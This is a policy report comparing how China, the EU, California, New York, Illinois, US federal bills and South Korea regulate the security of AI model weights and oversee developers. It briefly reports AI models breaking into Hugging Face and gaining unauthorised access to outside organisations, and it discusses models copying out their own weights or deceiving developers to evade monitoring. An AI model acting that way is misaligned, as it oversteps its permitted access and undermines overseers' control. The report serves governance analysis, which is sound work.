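An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, it includes a general clause under which the government will strengthen the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The clause gives future rules a firmer legal basis but does not set a new test.

Other measures cover specific products. China finalised a regulation on AI companions. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes it as softer than the draft in several respects but stricter on protecting children. Chambers reports that companion services must undergo a security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users. The same issue of AI Safety in China covers a 90-page report on AI agents by a major standards body, which maps 11 threats and proposes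 eight new standards. Agents may need a different kind of test, because a bank of questions shows little about what a system does when it can browse the web or make payments.

China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a July draft standard that would classify and grade the security risks of AI applications. Grading could let regulators concentrate on the riskiest services. In 2024, a lawyer told Bit Wise that the regulator was considering something similar because it could not keep up with filings. There were 190 filed services in August 2024, and the number has since grown more than sixfold.

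China still has no general AI law. *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covered drafts by legal experts in October. In its November notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China still cited the 2023 interim measures as the basis for filing.

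## The EU code of practice: security reports to a regulator

Like China's regulator, the European Union judges how a developer protects its models largely from documents, but it asks for much fuller ones. Developers that follow its code of practice send the regulator a detailed, confidential security case for their most capable models. The security case is not scored and has no pass mark.

### The law and the code

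The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models advanced enough to cause harm across society. The act as adopted presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for such a model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate".

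*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out ten commitments. The sixth covers security, and the seventh covers reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Commission's guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. The code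 states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signing does not give a company immunity.

### The attackers a developer must name

The security commitment covers unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. This is broader than RAND's scale and would probably include an incident like the one in which outsiders used Mythos Preview with a contractor's login. The commitment applies until the company publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

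A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. When a company releases a stronger open model, any closed models that are less capable than it also become exempt. The code does not explain how to compare two models when each is better at different things.

For every other model, the developer first sets a "Security Goal", which states the attackers its defences should stop. Two kinds are compulsory:

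- **Outside groups without state backing.** The code describes them as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have their own infrastructure for attacks but no existing access to the company.
- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and spies who have got themselves hired. They also include AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. Accidental leaks count too.

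RAND's SL3 describes almost the same attackers, including the ten professionals and the budget of one million, but the chapter doesn't use RAND's levels. It mentions the RAND report once, as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, uses SL3 as a sample goal for several kinds of dangerous model and notes that the code does not prescribe it.

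One advantage of describing attackers directly is that the code does not depend on one research organisation's list of controls. But the definition will become outdated, as RAND's levels do, because AI will let a team of ten do more each year.

The compulsory list of threat actors does not include state hackers. The developer must add any "other expected threat actors" based on what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The developer therefore decides first whether to include states, though it would be hard to argue that no state wants to steal one of the world's best models.

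The definition of insiders is demanding. Anthropic, a signatory, has admitted that its defences against sophisticated insiders are insufficient, so the AI Office has an obvious reason to ask how Anthropic's measures meet the goal the company set under the code.

### The listed measures and the alternatives

The developer then has to achieve 25 objectives in five groups. The code lists at least one measure for each.

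| Group | Objectives | Example of an objective | Listed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Reduce the risk of malicious code running on company machines | Regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Software and people with access to weights | 4 | Reduce the risk of weights leaking out | Limits on how fast data can leave |
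| Insiders | 4 | Reduce the risk of a model copying itself out | Isolated environments around models |
| Assurance | 7 | Check the protection against insiders | Periodic tests of staff integrity |

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report. For example, the listed measure of confidential computing uses special hardware to shield data while a chip is working on it. A developer whose chips lack this feature might propose physically isolated machines instead. The AI Office would then have to decide whether isolation protects the weights equally well.

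This flexibility suits a field where the best defences are still unsettled, but it makes checking harder. Only two of the listed measures set a numerical minimum. Encryption must offer at least 256-bit security, and the developer must review who and what can access the weights at least every six months. Several others apply only "as appropriate", and a developer may phase in the required measures as a model becomes more capable.

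The code's provision for independent security checks is weak. A developer should get regular outside security reviews if its "internal expertise is inadequate". The largest companies, which have the most valuable models, are the most likely to decide that their own experts are good enough. The code is stricter about tests of what a model can do, which must involve independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

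The reporting rules also treat model tests and security differently. A developer that used no outside evaluator for its model tests has to explain why in its report. For security, it only has to attach any outside reviews that are available. If it commissioned none, it is not specifically required to explain why.

The remaining checks are mostly the developer's responsibility. They include frequent simulated attacks, bug bounties, software to detect intruders and a team that responds to its alerts.

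### One claim, from framework to public summary

If a developer claimed that only 20 employees could reach a model's weights without going through restricted software, the claim would pass through four stages.

1. The developer writes a safety framework. This describes in general terms which protections it needs at each level of risk, for example strict limits on staff access for any model that could help amateurs make biological weapons. The AI Office gets the full text within five business days of the company's final approval.
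2. The developer writes a model report. This gives the Security Goal, all the security measures in place and an explanation of how they meet the goal. Here the developer would describe the limit of 20, how employees get approval and why the arrangement should stop a dishonest researcher.
3. The developer gives the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, through a secure channel if the report is not public. It may black out only what national security laws require.
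4. If a public summary is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, the developer publishes one. This might say only that "a small number of authorised staff" can reach the weights.

Stage 3 has an exception for a company that the AI Office believes is acting in good faith. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it sends an interim version that explains why it considers the risks acceptable but can omit the section on security measures. Customers could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator reads how the company protects it.

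Because developers are allowed to black out secrets, their reports could also omit some defences against the most capable attackers, foreign states. An American developer that works with US intelligence agencies might be legally barred from telling the AI Office about those defences.

For its most capable models on the market, a developer normally sends an updated report every six months, with a list of changes. It must also revise the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. If the number of employees with access rose from 20 to 200, the developer would probably have to report it, though the code sets no numerical threshold.

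The public version can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken security or safety measures if published. The developer chooses what to remove, and the code does not require it to mark the gaps, so a reader cannot tell whether a security section is short because the developer removed material or because it has few measures in place. A developer does not have to publish a summary of a model report if the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

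Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are both public. Summaries of individual model reports are harder to identify because the code does not prescribe a title or format for them. Most developers already publish a system card, which describes a new model's abilities and safeguards, and can use it as the summary.

### Judging adequacy without a score

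Under the code, a developer judges in several steps whether its security is "adequate". It considers how much harm a stolen model could do, which attackers might try to steal it and whether its security measures would stop them. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone gets around the measures. The AI Office can question each step.

This makes it hard to hide a weakness behind strengths elsewhere. A developer that achieved 24 of the 25 objectives would score 96% on a simple checklist, but under the code it would have broken a commitment. The failure could be serious if the missing objective was to screen staff before giving them access to weights. The developer could still argue that it had achieved the objective by other means, but only in writing.

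The drawback is that the developer also sets the goal. A company that names only the two compulsory kinds of attacker can truthfully report that it has met its goal even if a foreign intelligence service could steal the model. A more careful company that also names states might have to report that it falls short. Judging each developer only against its own goal would penalise the second company for setting a harder goal and honestly reporting the shortfall.

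The AI Office can partly correct for this because it receives reports from competing developers. It can ask why one company expects attacks by states and another, with an equally capable model, does not. The code also says that "state of the art" must go beyond "best practice", which is what providers of these models accept as best, and signatories recognise that they will often need to reach the state of the art. A company therefore cannot always defend weak security by pointing out that its rivals do the same, a defence that Google's framework allows.

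Two competent officials could read the same report and disagree, and the chapter does not require the AI Office to publish its conclusion or its reasoning.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models released before the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. An amending law called the AI Omnibus kept the same enforcement date for general-purpose models. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it postponed separate rules on certain high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

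According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026), an article from a Chinese business news outlet, the AI Office's main powers are to demand documents and information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, which gives companies a reason to answer accurately even when the answer is embarrassing.

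The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies would prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She would not name the recipients, but said that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

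In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews, connects these requests to two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, so it was at least reading them critically.

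The security commitment only partly covers the incidents. Nobody stole a model, but the commitment requires isolated environments to reduce the risk of a model copying itself out, and an environment that lets a model reach another company's servers may also let it copy out its weights. The code's rules on serious incidents apply more directly. They require a company to file a first report within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

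Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both report that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches in these cases. One difficult case is a model that a company tests internally but has not yet sold in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, a model's life begins with its main training run, and companies should manage risks throughout. This supports the Commission's position on models that later go on sale, but its case seems weaker for a model that never reaches the European market.

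A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It had not done so by early December. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month (2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

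### What confidentiality gains and costs

Confidentiality lets the developer tell the AI Office which software its 20 authorised employees use and which weakness it has not yet fixed. It should also make companies more candid, since they can admit a fault to a regulator without alarming customers or having competitors advertise it.

The objection is that the public cannot check these reports. A customer who reads a summary doesn't know which attackers the developer named in its security goal, what it removed from the full report or whether the AI Office was satisfied. Independent researchers often find faults that companies and regulators miss, but they would have only the summary to work from, and the full report would add little to the scorecards that outsiders build.

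This is less serious if the AI Office can do the checking instead. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the office's evaluation unit, which has to deal with some of the world's largest technology companies. Evaluating a model also reveals little about who can copy its weights. The office depends mainly on what the company writes, any outside reviews and its own follow-up questions to find that out.

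The first major incident was the Hugging Face break-in. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. According to a linked Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the act. Both could be true if the notice came after the blog post, or if Benifei did not know about the notice. Such notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell.

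Collecting the reports also creates a new target, because the security plans of several leading developers would be very valuable to a hostile state. The code (full text reproduced on an unofficial site by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*) cites Article 78 of the act, which requires authorities to keep such information confidential and protect it with effective cybersecurity. Developers have to trust the AI Office to do that.

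Two features could reduce that dependence on trust. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that 200 people, not 20, can access the weights can report it. The code also lets outside security reviewers keep control over publishing their findings, within existing confidentiality agreements. A reviewer could therefore publish a general conclusion without the details, but only if the developer had commissioned a review and agreed to terms that allowed publication.

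## California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it: published descriptions of security

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers security, and to follow it. The EU, by contrast, receives its fullest account of a developer's security in confidence. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

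SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required companies to have security protections in place before they began training a model and to undergo yearly independent audits. SB 53 requires neither, but developers must describe the practices they choose.

The act covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's original threshold. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to publish a framework. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold little could therefore train a very capable model without describing how it protects the model.

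### One clause on model weights

A framework must cover ten topics, and security is the seventh. The developer must describe its approach to "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized alteration or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company.

The clause covers both theft and tampering, whether by insiders or outsiders. RAND's scale is narrower in that it leaves out tampering. But the clause doesn't clearly cover someone who uses a model without copying or changing it, as the group with the contractor's login did with Mythos Preview. It also doesn't cover training code, training data or research secrets.

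The act does not define "unreleased". The natural reading covers any weights that the developer has not published for download, including the weights of models that customers use over the internet. A narrower reading would cover only models not yet on sale, so a company would not have to say anything about the weights of its main product.

The clause specifies no attackers, controls or numbers, and sets no minimum level of detail. xAI's 2025 framework, since updated, said the company's security standards were sufficient to keep a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information. That sentence identifies an attacker but no control. A court might decide that it describes no practices, but the act doesn't settle the point. The lack of a required level of detail is odd, because the legislature's own findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

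### Reports, redactions and fines

The framework is one of four regular disclosures.

| Disclosure | Who must make it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, reviewed at least yearly | Large developers | The public |
| Transparency report for each new or substantially changed model | All covered developers | The public |
| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
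| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | The Office of Emergency Services |

A transparency report must include the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took under the framework. They could describe security under that last item, but no item requires it. Developers can put all of this in a system card.

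A developer may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better for readers than the EU code, which lets a developer cut its public summary without showing where it made cuts. However, the rule doesn't require a developer to explain why it left something out of the original text.

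The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A violation can be a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Smaller developers have some of the same duties, but the section on fines does not mention those developers. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and the EU's maximum fine would be 15 times as large.

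It is unclear how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the weights, then makes 40 copies with one approval each. The Attorney General could claim 40 violations and seek up to $40 million in penalties, while the developer could argue that it made one mistake. If the developer had promised only "appropriate controls on copying", there would probably be no violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise using the vaguer wording.

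A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

### A theft that nobody has to report

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

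SB 53's definition of an incident leaves a large gap in the reporting of security breaches. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and secretly ran it, the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell California unless someone was hurt. By then, it might be impossible to trace the harm to the stolen copy.

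The other three kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but it must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is hard to classify because nobody was reported hurt, and lawyers could argue over whether the models used deception and whether a test of hacking ability counts as a test designed to provoke it.

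Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services is to publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, so the act's first year has passed without an official count. The office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, so White House rules on incident reporting could one day replace California's.

### Who can blow the whistle

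Employees may be the only people who can tell whether a published description is true. Under SB 53, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If an employee shows that making such a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

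SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to "covered" employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who guards the model weights probably qualifies, but a technician who notices an unregistered copy on an old server may not. The definition does not mention contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

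### What three frameworks let a reader check

Developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 existed. METR dates the first to September 2023, and the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published them. SB 53 most importantly adds legal force, so the exact wording of a framework matters, and the best-known policies of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI differ a good deal.

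| Developer | What it states about security | What it leaves out | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Recommends security levels based on RAND's goals | The level it has reached | Hard to say, since Google may judge weaker security adequate |
| Anthropic | "Will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections | The controls that future models will need | Dropping a protection without replacing it |
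| OpenAI | Will not deploy a "High" capability model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks | How much protection is enough | Deploying such a model before its leaders accept the safeguards |

Anthropic's sentence is the easiest to test because the company described its ASL-3 protections in a separate report in 2025. An employee or auditor could check whether each protection in that report is still in place. An outsider could read the report but could not inspect the company. OpenAI's promise is mostly about procedure, so an investigator could check whether the right people approved a decision but would struggle to show that they decided badly. Google's is the hardest to enforce because it is a recommendation, and the company can depart from it without violating it.

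These passages are so general that they contain little an attacker could use, so there is little to redact. Amazon's 2025 framework gave more detail, but a reader still could not confirm that Amazon applied the measures it listed.

In addition to their older, voluntary policies, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework. If a company treats the newer document as its framework under the act, a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may be harder to enforce. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both documents.

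Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, traces how a concern about a model's abilities passes through thresholds, evaluations, safeguards, internal review and selective disclosure before it reaches a public document. Most of the evidence about security is left out in the process. Readers can compare which subjects the companies mention, whether they write "will" or "may", and how they justify changes, but not how many people can access the weights, which attackers the defences have withstood in tests, or how long serious flaws go unfixed. SB 53 does not require companies to publish these security details, and two companies that volunteered them would probably measure them differently.

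### "Trust but verify"

SB 53's design comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group set up after the veto of SB 1047. The report based its principles on "trust but verify", which has since become the usual description of the act.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who both co-wrote the study, had made a similar case in *California Just Passed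 the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025), calling the act a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

The study counts the level of detail required in frameworks among California's early choices, which will shape how the state manages risk for years. On verification, it concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Such information is particularly relevant when model weights are stolen.

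One of the study's authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has since joined Anthropic. These ties are a reason to read the study's judgement of the overall design with some care, though its list of what is missing is unflattering to both the state and the companies.

So far, SB 53 has relied more on trust than on verification. It creates no inspections and requires no audits. The Attorney General can sue and might then obtain the unredacted documents, but first needs a reason to suspect a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a serious objection for security, because outsiders can't see a company's weak access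 controls until someone exploits them.

ARI (2026) argues that companies which define safety on their own terms have no standards at all, so it wants the federal government to set standards and examine each developer from the outset. Examiners would inspect the developer's practices and assess whether it follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) instead considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The Future of Privacy Forum reports other critics' concern that even SB 53's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. Some also worry that published security details help attackers, which is partly why the redaction rule exists.

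The argument about speed is strong for defences specific to AI, such as ways to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems, because nobody yet knows which work best. It is weaker for ordinary security, where counting the people who can copy a file, or the days a serious flaw stays open, will make as much sense in five years as it does now. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford to keep these counts. Some figures might help attackers, which is a good reason to leave them out of public documents, but an auditor or regulator could still see them.

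### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, closely follow California's SB 53. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds that the three laws are very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits that Illinois requires. The table also includes the first federal proposal, based on the comparison in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

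| | California | New York | Illinois | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must cover security of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | Same as California |
| Outside audit of the developer | Not in SB 53 | No | Yearly | Every six months |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, per day |
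| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Partly replaced by a narrower bill |

New York's law is much less severe than the bill that was before the governor in late 2025, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. But New York regulators can make detailed rules, so they could one day specify what a security description must contain.

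The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe its yearly compliance audits as a significant step beyond the other two states, and see the law as part of an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that the three states have created a national standard in practice. The second view seems closer to the truth on security, since a developer could probably satisfy all three states with one passage describing its security.

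*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an Illinois auditor will check whether a company complies with its own standards. This will catch a developer that promised two-person approval for copies but allowed them with one person's approval, though it will be much less effective when a developer promised only "appropriate" controls. Illinois also has no licensing system for auditors.

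California's governor signed two more bills in 2026 to add checks on AI, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new models by January 2028. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) notes that lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

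### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its framework requirement is much like California's, but differs in two ways that matter for security.

First, an incident would not need to involve actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights could be reportable before anyone was hurt. Unlike California's law, the draft does not count a model deceiving its developer as an incident. Second, a licensed outside organisation would review each large developer and see unredacted material. It would judge whether the company's measures against catastrophic risk were adequate, as well as whether it complied with the act, so a developer could not pass just by keeping weak commitments.

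In exchange, the draft included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably have suspended much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this ban made it harmful on balance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues more generally that Congress should treat state laws as useful tests. California's experience with the definition of an incident is a good example of what such tests can reveal.

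On 23 July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the bill's requirements, which vary with the size of the developer. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

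Anthropic circulated a rival bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says it has good provisions on companies' security protocols and on models that escape containment. He objects mainly to its enforcement, because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. One critic he quotes expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The security provisions would achieve little if developers could choose auditors who didn't examine their security closely.

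Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and that developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, a part Anthropic has promised to rewrite. In a statement included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the company's head of federal affairs described the draft as a translation of its policy ideas for a small number of congressional offices. The draft is still a proposal and has no bill number.

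OpenAI has proposed a federal system built around mandatory government tests before a model's release. In comments on that proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that it left "critical safety incident" undefined. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The institute argues that such definitions determine whether anyone can enforce a rule. Enforcement of SB 53 likewise depends on how "cybersecurity practices" is defined.

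California's legislators returned to the subject on 7 December 2026 with new bills, two of which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *RTFB*. He thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. SB 27 is more aggressive. It would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research and set minimum spending on safety and security. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports on a plan to station independent auditors inside the leading companies. All of these proposals are at the very start of the legislative process.

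The spending minimum in SB 27 would give California a number to check, which SB 53 does not, though only an input indicator.

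## Security disclosure by large companies: South Korea's figures and the US narrative

Since 2022, South Korea has required many large companies to publish how much they spend on security each year and how many people work on it. SB 27 would give California a similar spending figure. In 2023, the United States instead required listed companies to describe in prose how they manage cyber risk. Neither system was designed for AI developers, but both cover some of them.

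### What Korean companies publish

According to *A Study of the Effectiveness and Status of the Information Security Disclosure System* (Baek and Lee, 2021), the Korean scheme began in 2016. It was voluntary for its first six years. A filing has four parts: spending on security, dedicated security staff, certifications and outside checks, and other security activities. Companies submit it to a public website by 30 June, and it covers the previous calendar year.

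In 2026 the disclosure duty covered 693 companies, up from 666 the year before. Asia Economy's *Security Investment to Be Disclosed If Not Made* (2026) reports that 526 of them qualified as listed companies with sales of at least 300 billion won (about $200 million). The others are telecoms operators, data centre operators, large hospitals, cloud infrastructure providers and online services with at least a million daily users. A company that doesn't file can be fined up to 10 million won (about $7,000). Companies that disclose voluntarily get 30% off the fee for a government-backed security certificate.

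The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the scheme, defines two ratios:

- **Spending ratio** = security spending ÷ IT spending × 100
- **Staff ratio** = dedicated security staff ÷ IT staff × 100

Security spending is part of IT spending. It includes the year's depreciation on security equipment and software, running costs such as monitoring contracts, and the pay of the company's own security staff. The staff count is an average over the year, so it may not be a whole number, and it includes contractors as well as employees.

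Lotte Card, a credit card company, suffered a large leak of customer data in 2025. 박 (2026), in *롯데카드, 해킹사태 겪어도 정보보호 투자 비중 '10% 미만'*, reports that the company spent 128.37 billion won on IT that year, including 12.57 billion won on security, which gives a spending ratio of 9.8%. The company also reported 36.5 dedicated security staff, of whom 28.1 were its own and 8.4 came from outside. Its staff ratio would be 12.2% if the IT department had 300 people and 9.1% if it had 400.

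The newspaper's headline criticised Lotte Card for staying below 10%. The company would have reached 10% if it had classed another 264 million won of its IT budget as security, raising its reported security spending by only 2%. Much IT spending is hard to classify because a cloud contract or a new login system serves several purposes, so two honest accountants could easily differ by 2%.

A bigger problem with the spending ratio is that AI developers lower it when they buy chips. Suppose a developer spends 20 billion won on security out of 200 billion won on IT, a ratio of 10%. It then buys AI chips that add 800 billion won a year in depreciation. Its ratio drops to 2%, although it has not cut any protection. An otherwise identical rival that bought no chips would report a ratio five times as high. Spending per employee with access to model weights would be a fairer comparison, but the Korean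 form doesn't include that figure or anything else specific to AI models.

### How many filings are wrong

In 2025 the ministry checked the filings of 40 companies. *과기정통부, ’25년 정보보호 공시 검증 계획 발표* (2025), a note by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, explains the procedure. A team with experience in auditing accounts reviews each company's spending and staff figures, and a ministry committee makes the final decision. If the committee finds a serious error, the ministry asks the company to correct its filing and explain the change.

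*AI 기반 정보보호공시지원서비스* (2026), a leaflet by the accounting firm Samil PwC, puts the share of sampled filings that needed correction at 52.5%. The leaflet names no source and advertises a service that helps companies prepare their filings, so the firm benefits if errors seem common. The figure probably means that 21 of the 40 companies in the ministry's check had to correct their filings, since 21 is exactly 52.5% of 40 and the leaflet appeared a few months after the check was due to end.

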